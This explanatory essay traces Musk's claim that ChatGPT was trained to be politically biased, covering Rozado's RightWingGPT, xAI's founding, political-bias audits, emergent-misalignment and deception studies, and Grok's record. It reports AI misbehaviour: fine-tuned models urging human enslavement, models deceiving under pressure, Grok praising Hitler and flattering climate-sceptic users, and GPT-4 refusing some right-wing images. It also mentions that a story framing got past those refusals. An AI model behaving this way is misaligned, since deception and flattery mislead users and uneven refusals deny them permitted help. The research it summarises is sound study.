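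That follow-up was an interview with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, under the headline *OpenAI President on Musk Criticism: 'We Made a Mistake'*. Brockman told The Information that OpenAI had been too slow to let users further customise the chatbot's behaviour. Benzinga quotes him at greater length as saying that the system "did not reflect the values we intended to be in there" and that the company had not been fast enough to address it. He called the criticism legitimate but did not say that anyone had slanted ChatGPT on purpose.

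Brockman did not disown safeguards, and said there were some lines AIs should never cross. NAB Amplify, a broadcasting industry website, nevertheless described the mistake as building in safeguards against inflammatory answers. Brockman wanted the default ChatGPT to treat all sides equally, though he found it "hard to operationalize" what that meant. He also wanted users to be able to customise it "within broad bounds".

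### A chatbot with the opposite politics

David Rozado, whose tests had placed ChatGPT on the left, had just shown how far customisation could go. In February he fine-tuned an OpenAI model to give right-wing answers and half-jokingly named it RightWingGPT. According to the extract in Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT* (2023), he designed it as a rough mirror image of ChatGPT across the diagonal y = −x of a two-dimensional political chart. The usual chart runs from the economic left to the right horizontally and from libertarian to authoritarian vertically, so a left-libertarian chatbot at, say, (−5, −4) would have its mirror image at (4, 5), on the authoritarian right. Rozado therefore wanted answers that favoured traditional family values, low taxes and a strong military, and that accepted some loss of civil liberties in return for protection from crime and terrorism.

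He started from Davinci, a pretrained OpenAI model that shared a recent ancestor with ChatGPT. He placed it in the GPT-3 family in his original post and in the GPT-3.5 family in his later Manhattan Institute brief. He assembled 354 right-leaning answers to questions from 11 political orientation tests, along with longer answers to political questions. He reported 489 longer answers in the post, which an online discussion titled *The Crazy Years* quotes at length, but only 224 in the brief, where he did not explain the difference. He selected the answers by hand, drawing partly on conservative thinkers such as Thomas Sowell and Roger Scruton.

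To enlarge the set, Rozado had another OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, rephrase the material. This produced 5,282 prompt-answer pairs, or about six versions of each original if the post's count is right. The computing for trials, training and testing cost less than $300. That figure excludes Rozado's labour, and it is low because OpenAI had already paid for the pretraining.

Rozado gave the finished model political tests that he had not used in training, and it consistently scored right of centre, though the new tests covered some of the same topics as the old ones. He also let selected people talk to the model in a private demonstration, and all agreed that it leaned right.

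The experiment moved a model across the political chart with only a few thousand examples, so fine-tuning could have given ChatGPT its lean without much effort or any grand design, but this does not show that it did. Rozado's later paper, *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, tested models that had been through pretraining only. They did not show the chatbots' lean to the left, which suggests that it comes from later stages of training, but their answers were so often incoherent that he considers the result inconclusive. He also trained a left-wing model and a "depolarizing" one, so the technique is not limited to one political direction.

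RightWingGPT also shows that reversing a model's political slant doesn't by itself make it more truthful. Rozado chose the training answers for their politics, and his procedure included no fact-checking. A company that wanted the "factualness" Babuschkin spoke of would have needed different examples and tests.

Rozado meant the model as a warning. He expected people to drift towards chatbots that confirmed their views, which would deepen political division. He never released the model to the public, according to a New York Times report quoted on Slashdot. Jonathan Greenblatt, head of the Anti-Defamation League, which fights antisemitism, had a similar fear. He warned on 1 March of a "fragmented A.I. universe" like that of social media and network news, Daniel reported, and asked companies to disclose their training data and how they tested their products.

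### Objections to a rival

Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's work on AI ethics until Musk fired her, told Perrigo that Musk was undermining efforts to improve chatbots by treating measures that protect users as part of a "larger liberal conspiracy". She saw no business reason for this and called the intent "purely ideological and political". The talk of conspiracy is her summary; Musk's posts make the narrower claim that OpenAI trained a slant into its product, which Brockman partly conceded. Chowdhury could fairly answer that studies such as Rozado's did more to locate the fault than one-word posts and memes. Her warning that loose accusations can discredit useful safeguards is also sound, because the filters that Musk's admirers mocked were also meant to stop real abuse.

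Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, objected to the attack on "Closed AI". He said he was glad not to live in a world where anyone could make a nuclear weapon in the basement for $10,000, and he found it "ludicrous" to answer the danger of uncontrolled AI by giving it to more people. Musk and Altman had considered this question at the dinner where they decided to found OpenAI. Isaacson reports that they concluded many competing systems, each a check on the others, would be safer than a few in the hands of large corporations. That is a reasonable answer if the danger lies in who owns the AI, because rival owners can restrain one another. But Cohen had in mind systems that nobody can control, and the answer is weak in that case because every additional system is another chance of disaster.

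Sasha Luccioni, the Hugging Face researcher who had called "woke" a moot word for chatbots, thought a rival trained on similar data with a few tweaks would add nothing except cost and carbon emissions. RightWingGPT suggests that tweaks can change a chatbot's politics a great deal, but her question about what the world would gain from such a rival is still a good one.

Musk seemed to see some merit in these objections. At a Tesla investor event on 1 March he called AI "quite a dangerous technology" and said he feared he had done some things to accelerate it. Eight days later he registered an AI company in Nevada, and in the same month he signed an open letter asking developers to pause the training of powerful AI. That spring he told Isaacson that he could not "just sit around and do nothing" and that he was starting the company to make AI safe. His remark left open his critics' question of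 whether another competitor would slow the AI race or speed it up.

### TruthGPT and the founding of xAI

On 17 February, Musk posted, "What we need is TruthGPT," according to gHacks' *Elon Musk's latest project*. He used the name again in an interview with Tucker Carlson that Fox News broadcast on 17 April. He said ChatGPT "is being trained to be politically correct" and that he would build a "maximum truth-seeking AI" that tried to understand the nature of the universe. Business Report's *Elon Musk says his new AI will prioritise 'maximum truth-seeking'* (2023) notes that the interview included no detailed examples of untruthful training. Musk's view of ChatGPT had also changed. Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called 'TruthGPT'* (2023) reports that in the days after ChatGPT's release, he complained that the news media were neglecting it because "ChatGPT is not a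 far left cause".

Musk now tied truth to human survival, arguing that an AI that cares about understanding the universe is unlikely to annihilate humans because they are an interesting part of it. This argument assumes that an AI would preserve whatever interested it. Dazed pointed out that humans are intensely curious about nature yet have wiped out whole species. A curious AI might also learn what it wanted to know from a few people, or find something else more interesting.

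This idea also differs from the complaint about ChatGPT, though Musk used the word "truth" for both. The complaint was about what a chatbot tells its users, while the idea was about what an AI would want. An AI could answer every question honestly without caring about the universe, and one that cared a great deal about the universe might deceive people who got in the way of its research.

Isaacson, who spent time with Musk while writing his biography, reports more practical plans. Musk recruited Babuschkin personally but said that he would run the company himself. In April he gave Babuschkin's team three goals:

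1. a bot that could complete computer code as a programmer typed
2. a competitor to OpenAI's GPT models, with algorithms and training data that would ensure its "political neutrality"
3. an artificial general intelligence that could reason and would pursue truth, and to which a user could give a task such as designing a better rocket engine

Isaacson also writes that Musk worried about chatbots catching the "woke-mind virus". This supports the journalists who had connected the phrase with AI, although Isaacson paraphrases Musk here instead of quoting him.

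Neutrality was a more moderate aim than the meme had suggested, but Musk's team would still have to decide where the political centre lay, as anyone writing a political quiz must. Musk's most distinctive source of text was Twitter, which had more than a trillion posts and added some 500 million each day. A model trained on them would learn much about how people argue, but it would also absorb any political lean or errors the users had. Neutrality can also conflict with truth, because a chatbot that treats both parties' claims alike misleads its users when one party is wrong about a fact.

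Musk announced xAI on 12 July. Fortune (2023) counted twelve men on the company's website, including Musk and Babuschkin, most of whom had worked at Google or DeepMind. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, was to advise them. The company's stated mission was to understand the true nature of the universe, and CMSWire described its approach to safety as building an AI that was as curious and truth-seeking as possible. On 14 July, Musk said in a live audio session on Twitter that xAI was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI (McBride and Metz, 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*).

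The charge that ChatGPT was trained to be woke came up again in the same session. *Technology And The 'Truth'* (Robins-Early, 2023) reports that Alex Lorusso, a right-wing media activist, asked whether Musk had founded xAI because ChatGPT was "editorialising the truth", for instance by answering that there are more than two genders. Musk replied with his warning about training an AI not to say what it thinks is true. Lorusso's example is closer to a factual claim than a refused poem is, but it is a poor test of honesty because the answer depends on whether "gender" means biological sex or a social identity. A chatbot that presented either meaning as the only one would be taking a side. xAI had no chatbot of its own to test on the question until it released Grok later that year.

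## How the claim and the rival have fared since, late 2023 to 2026

xAI released Grok in November 2023. Since then researchers have tested the politics of Grok and its competitors with better tools than the quizzes Rozado gave ChatGPT that January. They have also tested two ideas on which Musk's charge depends: that a model with a left-wing lean says false things, and that training a model to say false things makes it dangerous.

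### Political lean and truthfulness

GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, seems to have portrayed the average American as more left-wing than he is. In *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025) had it answer a Pew Research Center political quiz 200 times as an average American would, then compared the results with Pew's survey of real people. They scored the answers to 19 questions from 0 to 1. For each rise of 1 in left-wing Americans' answers, GPT-4's answers rose by about 0.75, while the real averages rose by 0.45. The gap is imprecise because there were so few questions, and the test measured how GPT-4 portrays other people, which may differ from the positions it takes when answering as itself.

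Motoki and his co-authors also had GPT-4 write about the quiz's themes from average, left-wing and right-wing perspectives. On most themes the "average" text was closer to the left-wing one, though on American military supremacy it was closer to the right-wing one. When they asked for images, GPT-4 refused to depict some right-wing perspectives but no left-wing ones. They avoided the refusals by putting the request in a story, and saw nothing apparently offensive in the resulting pictures. Users had noticed the same unequal treatment with the Trump and Biden poems, and a fear of offensive content doesn't seem to justify it here.

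The American public also sees a lean. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed people anonymous answers from different models side by side and asked which way they slanted. In all, 10,007 Americans gave 180,126 ratings of 24 models on 30 political topics (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They rated OpenAI's models the most slanted and Google's the most neutral. On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw a left-wing slant in nearly every model's answers (Harrison, 2025). A short instruction to be neutral reduced the perceived slant. But a perceived slant is not necessarily an error, and the working paper, *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, warns that people may see a slant in plain facts.

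Developers now publish their own tests of political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from charged liberal to charged conservative, and had a GPT-5 model grade the answers from 0 (unbiased) to 1. OpenAI's older models scored 0.138 at worst, and its GPT-5 models did about 30 per cent better. The most common faults were presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and amplifying the user's emotive language. Charged liberal questions produced more biased answers than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's real answers show any political bias, but that figure is low partly because few people ask about politics. The company wrote the standard, tested only its own models and supplied the grader.

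*Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, tested models with 1,350 pairs of requests. Each pair asked for the same kind of help from opposite political viewpoints, and Anthropic scored whether the model helped both sides equally. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, Grok 4 96, Anthropic's own two models 95 and 94, GPT-5 89 and Meta's Llama 4 66. Anthropic's model did the grading, though GPT-5's grades matched 92 per cent of the time. This is close to a direct test of the complaints Musk endorsed in 2022 and 2023, and by late 2025 the problem had largely gone from most of the leading models. A model could still score well while leaning left when asked for its own opinion.

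How far left a model appears also depends on the test. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, cites one audit in which 25 of 26 models landed in the left-libertarian quadrant of the political compass test, and another in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. Many methods have found a left lean, but its size can't be judged without knowing how it was measured.

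None of these tests can show whether leaning left involves saying false things. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues addressed this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) by training models for truth and then examining their politics. They studied reward models, which are used in human-feedback training. Three existing reward models, trained on ordinary human preferences, scored left-wing statements higher than right-wing ones. The raters' politics could have caused this, so Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models without such ratings.

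Researchers trained pretrained models of three sizes to score true statements above false ones, using four separate collections: encyclopaedia facts, school science, questions that invite common misconceptions, and 4,000 very obvious facts and falsehoods. Political material made up about 2 per cent of one collection and under 1 per cent of the others, and the researchers removed what they found. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of statements, each pair containing one left-wing and one right-wing statement on the same topic. The left-wing statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and collection, and the gap was usually wider in larger models.

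This undermines the inference from "woke" to "lie", because if rewarding only accuracy can produce a left-wing lean, the lean is not evidence that anyone trained a model to say false things. The result does not show that left-wing statements are truer, however. The models trained on truth leaned left most strongly on labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values, and they preferred the right-wing side on taxation and the death penalty. Fulay and colleagues could not explain the lean. They checked whether the false statements and the right-wing ones shared a writing style, and found that this might explain the result on one dataset but not on the other three. Their largest model was also small by current standards, and another language model had written the political statements.

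Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, goes much further, concluding that any model trained to be honest and harmless must lean left. Honesty, he argues, means following expert consensus on matters such as climate change and vaccines, which the far right rejects more often. Harmlessness means avoiding harm and unfairness, which liberals put first, while companies don't instruct their models to honour loyalty, authority or the sacred, which matter more to conservatives. His point about honesty is a fair answer to Musk, but in his point about harmlessness he nearly concedes Musk's complaint, because somebody chose which values to include. "Must" is also too strong, because a model can be honest about the climate and decline to take sides on abortion, as Google's Gemma did in all 900 of its answers about abortion in Timoneda's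 experiment.

Researchers still disagree about where the lean enters. Hagendorff puts it in the later stages of training. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) points to the training text, reporting a strong correlation (r = 0.88) between the political stances in several open models' training data and the stances the models took. The text and the later stages of training could both contribute.

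The US government has adopted Musk's vocabulary. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The White House budget office issued guidance that December and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. If Fulay and colleagues' result for small reward models also holds for large chatbots, suppliers may struggle to meet both requirements.

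### Training a model to say false things

Musk's warning about training an AI to lie looks better now than it did in 2022. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write computer code with security holes, and the models began to misbehave in ways unrelated to code, such as claiming that humans should be enslaved. Researchers call this "emergent misalignment". OpenAI researchers also produced it by training GPT-4o on incorrect answers in several fields, such as car maintenance. Their paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), reports that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

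Training a model on wrong answers can also make it less honest. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked a model a factual question in neutral conditions to establish what it "believed", then put it under pressure, for example by having it sell a product it had reason to think was harmful, and counted how often it contradicted itself. On one part of the test, a small Llama model scored 34.3 for honesty after training on wrong answers to maths problems, compared with 56.9 after training on correct ones. Wrong medical answers had a similar effect, but the maths training did not reduce honesty on a part of the test about disinformation. When wrong medical answers made up 1 per cent of otherwise ordinary training data, honesty fell by 25 per cent in a Qwen model and by 8 per cent in the Llama model.

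The experiment closest to Musk's warning about an AI trained not to say what it thinks is true appeared in November 2026. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on false but harmless answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels of wrongness, and then asked it unrelated questions. The share of misaligned answers was 4 per cent after training on the mildest maths errors and more than 60 per cent after training on the worst. The more strongly the original model had disbelieved the answers, the worse it behaved after training on them.

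They then changed one fact at a time, using 12 recent news events that the model had already learned. They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to estimate how far the model represented a statement as true. Every trained model asserted the false version, but models misbehaved more when their internal activity still favoured the true one (r = 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another). Some of the training material was produced by telling the model to assert the falsehood, and some by describing a coherent world in which the falsehood was true. The second kind produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, apparently because the model came to represent the falsehood as true.

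Researchers can now roughly measure the gap between what a model says and what it represents as true, an idea that sounded vague in Musk's posts, and widening that gap can do harm. But the probes used to measure it are fallible. Fulay and colleagues note that the internal signs of truth researchers have found can shift when a statement is merely negated.

Other findings are more reassuring. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared late in training, when the model had nearly finished learning its narrow task, so developers can often avoid it by stopping sooner. In the paper's medical experiments, stopping early prevented the spread to general untruthfulness in 67 per cent of cases. The OpenAI researchers used 200 examples of good behaviour to suppress the misbehaviour that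 insecure code had caused. These findings describe a fault that developers can test for and often repair, which is far from the "deadly" danger Musk warned of.

Probably none of this applies to the political caution Musk complained about. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not test training a model to deflect or withhold information, which they say differs from training it on falsehoods. Epstein's refused essay and the missing Trump poem were cases of withholding. ChatGPT's denial that it had a political lean comes closer, but nobody has shown that the model represented it as false.

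Some Chinese models do say things they can recognize as false. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied models whose developers had trained them to censor subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of the Uyghurs. These models often refuse or change the subject, but they also assert falsehoods. When the researchers asked a model to classify its own answers, it was nearly as good at spotting the false ones as an uncensored model. Musk would need this kind of evidence about ChatGPT, and even that would not by itself establish the wider danger. Qwen is one of the censored families, yet the Qwen model in *Knowingly Wrong* mostly behaved well until its training answers became seriously wrong.

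### Grok's politics

Timoneda recounts that an early audit of Grok by Rozado, in December 2023, found that it too leaned left, and that xAI promised to make the chatbot more neutral. Musk blamed the internet text it was trained on. This was a reasonable explanation, but he had not applied it to ChatGPT a year earlier, when he treated that chatbot's lean as something OpenAI had trained into it. In 2026, Musk testified that xAI had partly drawn on OpenAI's models. If early versions of Grok learned from ChatGPT's answers, they could have picked up its politics that way.

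The public still did not see Grok as an anti-woke chatbot in 2025. Hall, one of the three researchers behind the slant ratings, writes in *AI's Political Architecture* that people judged Grok the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer.

By then Musk was trying hard to change it. In July he posted that he was "working on fixing" Grok's wokeness, and xAI revised the chatbot's system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. The New York Times put questions from an ideology survey to successive versions of Grok. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the newspaper's finding that by 11 July the updates had moved more than half of Grok's answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.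 Musk had complained most about those social issues, so editing the instructions gave him quick but clumsy control.

On 8 July Grok praised Hitler in posts on X (formerly Twitter) and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed a change, live for about 16 hours, that had made Grok echo users' extremist posts. It singled out instructions not to fear offending the politically correct and to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. The first instruction is nearly a definition of "based". As with Microsoft's Tay in 2016, the episode is weak evidence of what an AI "really thinks" without its safeguards, because by xAI's account Grok was copying users.

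Igor Babuschkin, whom Musk had recruited to build a more factual and reliable chatbot, left xAI five weeks later, on 13 August. He said he was starting an investment firm to support AI safety research and new companies, and that he had been moved by a conversation with Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on the risks of AI, about making the technology safe for the next generation. He did not give Grok's politics or the July posts as a reason for leaving.

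Grok's later results vary with the test. It did very well on Anthropic's measure of equal help that November and hardly ever refused a request. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through 20 role-played political dilemmas and had other models score the answers from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Seven models averaged between about 25 and 39, while Grok averaged −7.8. Grok's answers varied so much that its average was not statistically different from zero, and the paper's text also gives it a score of −22.7 without explaining the discrepancy. The judges gave a deliberately balanced answer about 15, so zero is not quite the centre of the scale. Grok stood out more for its manner than its politics, scoring 17.9 out of 20 on moral certainty, against 10.0 for Claude.

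The most detailed recent evidence comes from Timoneda's experiment of July 2026, which held 7,500 conversations with six AI systems, using scripted users who differed only in the political views they revealed early on. On abortion, Grok 4.3 declined to take a position 85 per cent of the time. When it did take one, its answers averaged 0.07 for strongly conservative users and about 4 for strongly liberal ones, on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). It therefore agreed with conservatives but gave liberals answers near the middle. Grok 3, which Timoneda had tested in February, had agreed with both sides and averaged 9.2 with strong liberals. The overall average barely shows this change if refusals are counted as neutral, moving only from 5.10 to 4.72. The figures for Grok 4.3 rest on only 122 answers, and an outsider cannot tell whether xAI intended the shift.

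ChatGPT was not neutral in this experiment either. GPT-5.5 nearly always answered. Its scores ran from 8.4 for strong liberals down to 4.8 for strong conservatives, the reverse of Grok's pattern.

Climate change is a better test of Musk's charge because the answer depends on evidence. With a user who had revealed nothing about themselves, Grok scored 9.6 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus. With strong sceptics its score fell to 6.8, while GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral stayed above 9.8. In roughly a quarter of its answers to sceptical users, Grok called the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. So Grok gave some people the opposite of its default answer, apparently because of their politics. This fits Musk's definition of lying better than any example he gave against ChatGPT. The most likely cause is flattery, the "sycophantic" behaviour OpenAI had warned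 of in February 2023. Grok's answers tended to move back towards the evidence when it was pressed for a direct answer.

xAI has also used its model to write an encyclopaedia, Grokipedia, which it presents as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared the two works' biographies of 1,614 American politicians. For nine in ten Republicans, Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it. For Democrats that was true only about half the time, because the most liberal politicians' biographies moved further left. Republicans whose races had attracted money from Musk's political action committee got no extra favour. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia exaggerates politicians' existing positions and does not favour a party, which is a different fault from the one Musk set out to cure,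 and a long way from the "political neutrality" he asked Babuschkin's team for in 2023.
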